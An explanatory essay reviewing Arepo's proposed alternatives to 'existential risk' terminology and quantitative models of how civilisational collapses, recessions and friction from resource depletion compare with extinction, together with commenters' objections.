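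### Who counts as "people"

On the first post, a commenter, Fai, asked why longtermists write of "humanity" and "future people" instead of all sentient beings, and guessed that the reason was mostly strategic. Another commenter, Pablo, denied that this was a bias and quoted Ord's explanation. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and he would include any new kinds of moral agent that humanity gave rise to.

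Fai replied that readers who miss such caveats, and perhaps some who don't, will still think mainly of humans. As evidence, Fai said that prominent longtermists had estimated the future's value by counting future humans or digital people. According to Fai, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* gives numbers for past and present animals but does not discuss how many there will be in the future. Pablo largely conceded and distinguished two possible misreadings. "Future people" may seem to exclude other sentient beings, but "future sentients" or "future moral patients" would avoid this problem. "Humanity's potential" may suggest the value that humans could experience, when it should mean the value they could create. Pablo knew of no good substitute for that phrase.

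Arepo defended "people" as easier to say and noted that philosophers often use "person" for more than *Homo sapiens*, but admitted that this can be confusing. Fai thought people could once have defended "mankind" on the same grounds. Arepo also believed that few philosophical longtermists would exclude animals from moral consideration. Fai broadly agreed, but said that longtermist funders had not supported a single animal welfare project for longtermist reasons.

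The choice of word matters for Arepo's scheme because contractions are changes in the number of people. A city built on a meadow adds people in the ordinary sense but may remove a far larger number of insects. Whether the city counts as an expansion depends on whether insects generate value, and how much. Grilo estimated that the welfare range of bees, per calorie consumed, is nearly 5,000 times that of humans. "Humanity" is no easier to define. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement on its meaning and argues that whether and how we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on the meaning we choose.

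### The cost of changing words

Ardenlk, another commenter on the first post, strongly agreed that it was odd to call a low-value interstellar future an existential catastrophe. But Ardenlk thought it would be more confusing to start using "existential risk" to mean extinction risk when a body of literature already used it more broadly. Arepo agreed that nobody should redefine the old terms, and said this was a reason to introduce new ones. Arepo expected people to keep saying "existential risk", though perhaps less often.

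This answers Ardenlk's specific worry, but readers have to learn the new terms, and a writer who uses both vocabularies has to translate between them. One commenter on the second post liked "milestone contraction" but found some of the other terms a little "nit-picky". An established phrase also caused confusion in the first post, whose title originally referred to "implicit bias". A commenter called Andre took the phrase in its social psychology sense, so Arepo changed it to "biasing assumptions".

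### The best case for the traditional terms

One reader of the second post wanted the community to adopt Arepo's terms, but asked whether anyone would argue for the traditional ones. The only reply was the worry about total utilitarianism, but there is a better case for the traditional terms in the philosophical literature.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord first consider using "existential catastrophe" to mean only extinction. They reject this definition using the example of a totalitarian regime that prevents all rebellion by mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage was done when the regime became secure. Arepo's proposal to class permanent states as premature extinction obscures this by drawing attention to the eruption.

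They then suppose that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. Bostrom's definition requires permanence, so it is unclear whether the takeover counts. If it doesn't count, the definition omits the kind of event that people should try to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

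If a free future is worth 100 and the chance of escape is 1 per cent, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. That drop makes it an existential catastrophe even if someone later overthrows the regime. The overthrow would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which expected value is much higher than before.

This definition meets several of Arepo's complaints:

- It doesn't require anyone to decide whether a state is literally unrecoverable, because the probability of recovery is already part of the expected value.
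- "Value" means whatever we care about, so the definition does not presuppose a totalising ethic. If everyone abandoned such ethics and stayed on Earth, only people who accept them would have to call it a catastrophe.
- It has a formal relationship to expected value, as Arepo's first criterion requires.

The coin toss is not a problem for Cotton-Barratt and Ord either, because they never divide value into numbers and wellbeing. Moving from A to B loses two ninths of the expected value, which is probably too little to count as a large fraction but is clearly not a gain.

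They also recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, since everyone understands it. This partly answers Arepo's complaint about the word "existential" and would be easy to adopt. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, another Forum post, lists extinction versus existential catastrophe among three distinctions that are arguably obvious but often overlooked.

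The definition is poorly suited to adding up losses. If the 1 per cent chance of escape later disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value has gone. In the example, the takeover removed 99 units of expected value and the loss of that chance removed 1, yet both count as existential catastrophes.

Greaves's refinements also answer other complaints, including the one about a contented civilisation that never leaves Earth. It is natural to treat the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event, but not humanity's failure to build one. On that reading, failing to settle space is not an existential catastrophe, though an event that made settlement much less likely could still be one. This largely removes the oddity of a catastrophe that nobody alive would notice.

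A more technical refinement concerns what it means for an event to "bring about" a loss. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent with advanced AI, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they see a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent, and that the future is worth nothing if it is permanent and 100 if it isn't. The expected value is then 90. If they discover the truth, it falls to zero. Under the simple formula based on conditional probability, the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe, even though it only reveals a loss that the takeover had already caused.

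Greaves avoids this with counterfactual imaging, which considers what would happen if the event occurred, holding fixed whatever the event doesn't cause. Discovering that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the probability stays at 10 per cent and the expected value at 90. Arepo's terms need the same refinement. A contraction is an event that changes "our expectation" of the number of people, so publishing an accurate but gloomy forecast could count as one.

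Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. This excludes the case of a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as that from extinction, but Greaves would exclude the case to keep attention on more realistic ones. Arepo considered permanence superfluous and would have little reason to add this restriction, since a short-lived loss of that size matters just as much to someone maximising expected value.

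Greaves also suggests that the word "existential" may be defensible, because the broader concept could concern the existence of a flourishing future for humanity.

Arepo's objection to cut-offs still applies to both definitions. In the earlier example, the milder collapse cut the chance of settling the stars from 50 to 40 per cent. That loses only a fifth of the expected value, which is below both of Greaves's thresholds. People who use the traditional terms can say that the collapse raises existential risk, but they need a separate estimate to say by how much.

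### Use since 2022

Arepo's terms do not seem to have caught on with other writers. The Forum files Arepo's first post under *Existential catastrophe*, the concept it criticises, and in March 2025 it filed an announcement of an "Existential Choices Debate Week" there too. Academic authors have also kept the term "existential risk", as in Greaves's 2024 survey of definitions in the philosophy journal *The Monist* and the title of MacAskill and Assadi's 2026 paper. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) presents existential risk as closely related to extinction risk.

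Arepo has largely returned to ordinary vocabulary as well. The October 2025 essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* keeps "milestones" and "time of perils", but it discusses "non-extinction catastrophes" instead of the 2022 posts' "contractions" and measures success by the probability of "flourishing", which means becoming stably interstellar. Despite its title, the essay does not accept the older concept of existential risk. Arepo argues that "nothing and everything is an existential risk": humanity always retains some potential to flourish, so it never strictly suffers an existential catastrophe in the classic sense, but repeated collapses could reduce its chances almost to zero.

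## What a recession or a collapse costs compared with extinction

Arepo designed the hierarchy to be quantified. *Courting Virgo*, the sequence it belongs to, measures loss as a reduction in humanity's chance of colonising the Virgo supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. A financial crisis and the loss of all industry can both lower that chance, so in principle the same scale can measure both.

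### Civilisation as a set of states

The third post sorts civilisations by technology. A civilisation may be preindustrial, industrial, in a time of perils, multiplanetary (with at least two self-sustaining settlements) or interstellar, or it may have died out. Each state has some probability of leading to each of the others, except for extinction and interstellar spread, which are final. The model is a Markov chain, meaning that the next step depends only on the present state. A state's chance of success is the total probability of all the routes from it to the interstellar state. A milestone contraction is a move back to an earlier state.

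Arepo offers three versions of the model. In the simplest, a civilisation that has collapsed five times has the same prospects as one that has never collapsed. The next version counts collapses, so prospects can worsen as resources run down. The most detailed version also divides the time of perils into "progress years", so a recession can push civilisation back a year or two within the same state.

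In November 2023 Arepo revised the simplest version to separate the present time of perils from all later ones. A rebuilt society would have to survive its own equivalents of the Cuban missile crisis to get back to today's level, and it would have few fossil fuels left. But it could learn from at least one collapse and from the remains of one advanced civilisation.

How fast the odds worsen affects what longtermists should do. If they worsen quickly, humanity has only a few attempts, and saving resources that several civilisations could reuse, such as phosphorus, may help more than speeding up the first rebuilding. If they hardly worsen, humanity may have hundreds of attempts, and even a mild harm that persists through all of them could add up to a large loss. Asking only whether civilisation would "recover" doesn't distinguish these cases.

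In 2024 Arepo released two calculators based on these models, a simple one that runs in a browser and a full one with about 65 parameters. Both treat an interstellar future as worth a fixed, enormous amount and any other future as worth almost nothing by comparison. This sets aside the link between population and wellbeing that complicated the coin toss, and it makes losses easy to compare. If an event changes the chance of an interstellar future from p to q, the loss is (p − q)/p of the loss from extinction.

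Arepo ran the full calculator on a pessimistic and an optimistic set of inputs, and the pessimistic set was closer to Arepo's best guess. A third set came from David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters. The losses below are fractions of the loss from extinction, and a negative loss is a gain.

| | Arepo, pessimistic | Denkenberger | Arepo, optimistic |
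|---|---|---|---|
| Present chance of becoming interstellar | 38% | 62% | 70% |
| Fall to preindustrial technology | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Fall to industrial technology | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Becoming multiplanetary | −0.50 | −0.16 | −0.03 |

Arepo admits that the inputs are guesses, but argues that funders who spend everything on preventing extinction already rely on numbers like these without stating them. That seems fair, but the method settles little by itself. In the table, the estimates for a fall to industrial technology differ by a factor of about 17.

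Arepo also estimated the value of averting smaller events, though the post calls these estimates very naive. By these estimates, averting Covid-19 would have been worth about 0.02 to 0.3 per cent as much as averting extinction, and averting a great-power war without nuclear weapons would be worth about 0.09 to 2 per cent as much.

### Ten lost years

The third post works through a simpler case by hand. Suppose the annual risk of a milestone catastrophe during the time of perils is 0.2 per cent, and an economic depression sets civilisation back ten years. The extra ten years add about 2 percentage points to the chance of such a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cut the chance of eventual success by 20 per cent, the depression reduces long-term value by about 0.4 per cent (20 per cent of 2 per cent).

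Extinction would destroy all of it, so preventing a depression like this would be worth as much as preventing an extinction event 250 times less likely. Arepo concludes only that depressions could compete with direct extinction risks if they were far more likely or far easier to prevent. Elsewhere in the post, Arepo suggests that the 2008 crisis might have set the world back a couple of years, which by the same arithmetic would be a loss of about 0.08 per cent.

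The calculation treats each lost year as equally dangerous. The harm would be smaller if a slump delayed new weapons as well as new rockets, because the extra years would come at an earlier and perhaps safer level of technology, but larger if hardship made war more likely. Arepo offers the figures only as a rough indication of what is worth considering, and they can't support much more than that.

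### The unit of extinction and friction

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (an October 2025 essay) replaces the chain of states with a short formula. It defines flourishing as being an interstellar species for much of the time until the universe becomes uninhabitable. One unit of extinction is the expected value humanity would lose by dying out today, so a catastrophe that halves the chance of flourishing is a loss of half a unit. The loss can exceed one unit if an event turns a good future into one worse than nothing.

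The chance of getting through the time of perils without a collapse is

p = (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>

where r is the annual risk that civilisation brings itself down with its own technology and N is the number of years the passage takes. Arepo dates the start to the first nuclear explosions in 1945. By 2025 humanity had survived 80 of these years, so its own exponent is N − 80.

Arepo uses three values for N. The first, 120 years, is double Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed for a Mars colony. The second, 155 years, is based on a forecasting site that gave roughly even odds of a self-sustaining colony by 2100. The third, 360 years, reflects the answers of the two most conservative of the five people Arepo polled. A Mars colony is a long way from an interstellar civilisation, as Arepo acknowledges, so the shorter figures are optimistic.

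For r, Arepo uses 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, based on published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and 1.6 per cent, based on Cold War close calls. The highest figure starts from three guesses:

- President Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, so Arepo gives peace a two-thirds chance.
- Three officers on a Soviet submarine had to agree to a nuclear launch, and one refused. If each had a one-third chance of refusing, at least one would refuse about 70 per cent of the time.
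- Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, declined to report an apparent American attack. Arepo supposes a 50 per cent chance that someone in his position would have reported it and a 50 per cent chance that his superiors would then have retaliated, which leaves a 75 per cent chance of peace.

Multiplying these gives a 35 per cent chance of having avoided nuclear war, equivalent to a risk of 1.3 per cent a year over 80 years. Arepo rounds this up to 1.6 per cent to allow for other near misses and other weapons. But r is meant to be the risk of collapse, and not every nuclear war would bring down civilisation, so this figure looks high even if the guesses are right.

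A civilisation that collapses has to start the time of perils again, with poorer resources. It has burned its fossil fuels, washed phosphorus into the sea and left its metals to corrode. Arepo calls the resulting slowdown friction, f, and assumes that each collapse multiplies the length of the passage by the same factor. For the kth civilisation, counting ours as the first,

p<sub>k</sub> = (1 − r)<sup>N × f<sup>k−1</sup></sup>

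With r at 0.1 per cent and N at 120, our own chance is 0.999<sup>40</sup>, or 96 per cent. At friction 16, the next civilisation needs 1,920 years and its chance is 15 per cent. The loss from a collapse is therefore (96 − 15)/96, or about 0.84 units of extinction. The loss is about 0.36 units at friction 4 and about 0.12 at friction 1.4.

Even without resource depletion, a collapse would cause a loss of about 0.08 units, because the next civilisation would have to get through the 80 years that ours has already survived. So nearly two thirds of the loss at friction 1.4 does not come from depletion.

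Arepo bases the three levels of friction loosely on how much energy different sources return for the energy invested in them. At 1.4, nuclear power, salvage or a leaner economy makes up for most of what is missing. At 4, a few fossil deposits are still accessible. At 16, most energy has to come from solar power with no gains in efficiency, or several shortages make one another worse. Arepo thinks a reasonable estimate could be well above 16, but doubts that anyone can sensibly estimate friction even to within an order of magnitude.

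The essay illustrates friction with a civilisation that lives on the apples of a very tall tree. It picks the lowest ones first, so if the civilisation collapses, its successors need long ladders from the start. Michael Dickens objected, and Arepo agreed, that this parable is about recovery, since people who have rebuilt the tall ladders have no further problem. The formula avoids this objection because it lengthens the dangerous period after a society has regained the technology to destroy itself.

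### Counting later attempts

The costs above compare our chance of getting through without a collapse with the next civilisation's chance of doing the same. But a civilisation that fails may be followed by another. A fuller comparison, which is not Arepo's, assumes that humanity always regains the technology to destroy itself and may try any number of times. After one collapse, the chance of eventual success is then

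1 − (1 − p<sub>2</sub>)(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)(1 − p<sub>4</sub>)…

and the present chance is the same expression with (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) included in the product. The table again uses r = 0.1 per cent and N = 120. Without rounding the percentages first, the cost at friction 16 is closer to 0.85 than 0.84.

| Friction | Next civilisation's chance | Cost if only its attempt counts | Cost with unlimited attempts |
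|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 84% | 0.12 | Below 0.001 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

At a friction of 1.4, a single collapse hardly matters because humanity has several more good chances. At a friction of 16, allowing further attempts changes almost nothing, because the third civilisation would need about 30,000 years and has practically no chance of succeeding.

It is optimistic to assume that recovery is certain. The essay quotes MacAskill's estimate that the chance of recovery is at least 95 per cent with current resources, but below 90 per cent once the easily accessible fossil fuels have gone. If each collapse has a 90 per cent chance of recovery, the loss from a collapse at friction 1.4 is about 0.11 units, nearly all of it from the risk of never rebuilding. The result at low friction also depends on the optimistic values of r and N. With r at 0.3 per cent and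 N at 155 years, unlimited attempts and certain recovery reduce the loss from 0.35 to about 0.13 units, which is still substantial.

So unless the time of perils is much more dangerous than the lowest estimates imply, Arepo's conclusion holds only if friction is high or there is a real chance that civilisation never rebuilds. The check also treats the attempts as independent. But if nobody knows the true value of r, a collapse is evidence that it is high, so we should expect later attempts to go worse than the formula suggests.

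### Grilo's low estimates

Vasco Grilo had found the 2022 posts valuable, but by the time the calculators came out he was much less optimistic about the approach. Setting aside transformative AI, he put the annual risk of human extinction at about 6 × 10<sup>−12</sup> from nuclear war and about 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> from asteroids and comets. He also expected that if humans went extinct, another intelligent species would very probably evolve and regain our prospects.

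Arepo distrusted such precise estimates for events we have virtually no information about, and replied that a collapse could matter a great deal even if direct extinction were very unlikely. Survivors might spend millennia exposed to natural disasters, or centuries with dangerous biotechnology and too few resources to leave Earth. They might regain modern technology quite easily but be unable to advance beyond it.

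Arepo also doubted that a new species would have a billion years to evolve, and thought 100 to 500 million more likely. Even with Grilo's average wait of 132 million years, the chance that no successor appears rises from 0.05 per cent over a billion years to about 2 per cent if Earth has 500 million years left, and to 47 per cent if it has 100 million. A successor would also find Earth's fissile materials depleted.

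Grilo replied that modelling a second or third collapse is only worthwhile if a collapse is reasonably likely in the first place. He estimated the chance that the climatic effects of nuclear war would kill half the world's population before 2050 at about 3 in a million. At Arepo's lowest value of r, the chance of a collapse over the same period is about 2.6 per cent, nearly 8,000 times higher. The two figures don't cover quite the same events, since r includes pandemics and a collapse might not require so many deaths. But a gap this wide mostly reflects a disagreement about how dangerous the world is, which the calculators can't resolve. Arepo accepted that the calculators might not suit someone with Grilo's views.

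### What it would mean for priorities

Arepo concludes in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* that longtermists should work to reduce the risk of non-extinction catastrophes almost as urgently as the risk of extinction, and arguably more urgently if milder catastrophes are more likely. Dickens objected that this depends on the numbers. He argued that expressing the harm of a collapse in units of extinction, as the model does, doesn't by itself show that the two risks are similarly important, and his sense was that they aren't. He asked what assumptions would make non-AI catastrophes more important than extinction from AI.

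Arepo replied that this would be extremely hard to model sensibly, and listed ten things a model would have to estimate. The earlier models covered only three of them. As a rough answer, Arepo assumed an annual catastrophe risk of 1 to 2 per cent, which gives 20 to 35 per cent over "10-20" years, and assumed that a collapse would reduce the chance of flourishing by at least 10 per cent. On these assumptions, such catastrophes would be a bigger threat than AI under the more conservative estimates of AI risk, but a smaller one under the most pessimistic.

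These figures favour Arepo's case. The range of 20 to 35 per cent fits a 20-year period, and over ten years the risk would be only 10 to 18 per cent. The annual risk is also close to the essay's highest value for r. At the lowest value, with 40 years of peril left, the chance of a collapse is about 4 per cent. Multiplying by the losses calculated earlier gives an expected loss of 0.5 to 3.3 per cent of long-term value, depending on friction. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10 per cent over a century. Dickens's objection therefore holds on the essay's most favourable assumptions, though not on all of them.

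Under the formula, faster progress also increases the chance of success. If new technology halved the 40 remaining years but raised the annual risk from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent, the chance of success would rise from 96 to 97 per cent. Arepo accepts that acceleration could be worth some extra risk, but strongly prefers acceleration without it.

### Reclaimed technology

Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have informally suggested that future civilisations might have an easier time than ours, because we have left so much refined material on the ground. Arepo expects the effect to be small, because rebuilding gets harder with every collapse and a one-off supply of scrap can't offset that. Much of the scrap would also be gone within a few centuries. If recycling loses 5 per cent of a metal each time, half is gone after about 13 rounds, or 130 years at one round a decade. Dickens agreed that depletion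 probably outweighs salvage, but said he wasn't confident and doubted that anyone understood the question well.

Arepo's point about rising costs is weaker than it looks. How much to spend on preventing the next collapse depends on the prospects of the civilisation that would follow it, which would inherit our scrap. Using a constant friction means assuming that this first rebuilding is no easier, compared with our own development, than each later rebuilding is compared with the one before it.

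### If artificial general intelligence is close

Arepo grants that the essay is irrelevant if three things are true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities:

1. It will arrive in not much more than a decade.
2. If it goes wrong, it will drive humanity extinct.
3. If it goes well, it will solve all our other problems.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its AI timelines only slightly in its second-quarter update for 2026. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, it shortened them sharply and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

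The essay could still be relevant even if AI arrives early. If AI went wrong, it might bring down civilisation without causing extinction, for example by triggering a nuclear launch or shutting down communications, and preparations for rebuilding would still matter. If it went well, it might only speed up ordinary life, and humanity would face many of the same risks at a faster pace.

Early arrival would still weaken the case for working on other catastrophes, because it leaves less time for one to happen. Suppose AGI would secure an interstellar future in ten years, so that N is 90. With r at 0.1 per cent and friction at 16, a collapse would still mean a loss of about 0.76 units, but the chance of one in those ten years would be only 1 per cent. The expected loss would be about 0.8 per cent of long-term value, compared with 3.3 per cent if securing that future took 40 years.

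### "Nothing and everything is an existential risk"

Arepo's remark follows from the formula. However many times civilisation collapses, (1 − r)<sup>N × f<sup>k−1</sup></sup> stays above zero, so nothing is an existential risk in the classic sense. But everything is an existential risk in another sense, because each collapse lowers the later odds, as does any setback that prolongs the time of perils.

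Even with unlimited attempts, every civilisation might fail. If all had the same chance, one would eventually succeed, but with friction above 1 each has a worse chance than the last. The chances can shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to very little. At friction 4, with r at 0.1 per cent and N at 120, the third civilisation has a 15 per cent chance of success, while the fourth and all its successors together have less than 0.05 per cent.

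The "nothing" half of the remark is true only because the formula leaves out extinction, which the 2022 models included as a final state. If existential catastrophe is defined by expected value, a collapse that loses 0.84 units counts as one at Greaves's 50 per cent threshold but falls just short of her 90 per cent threshold.
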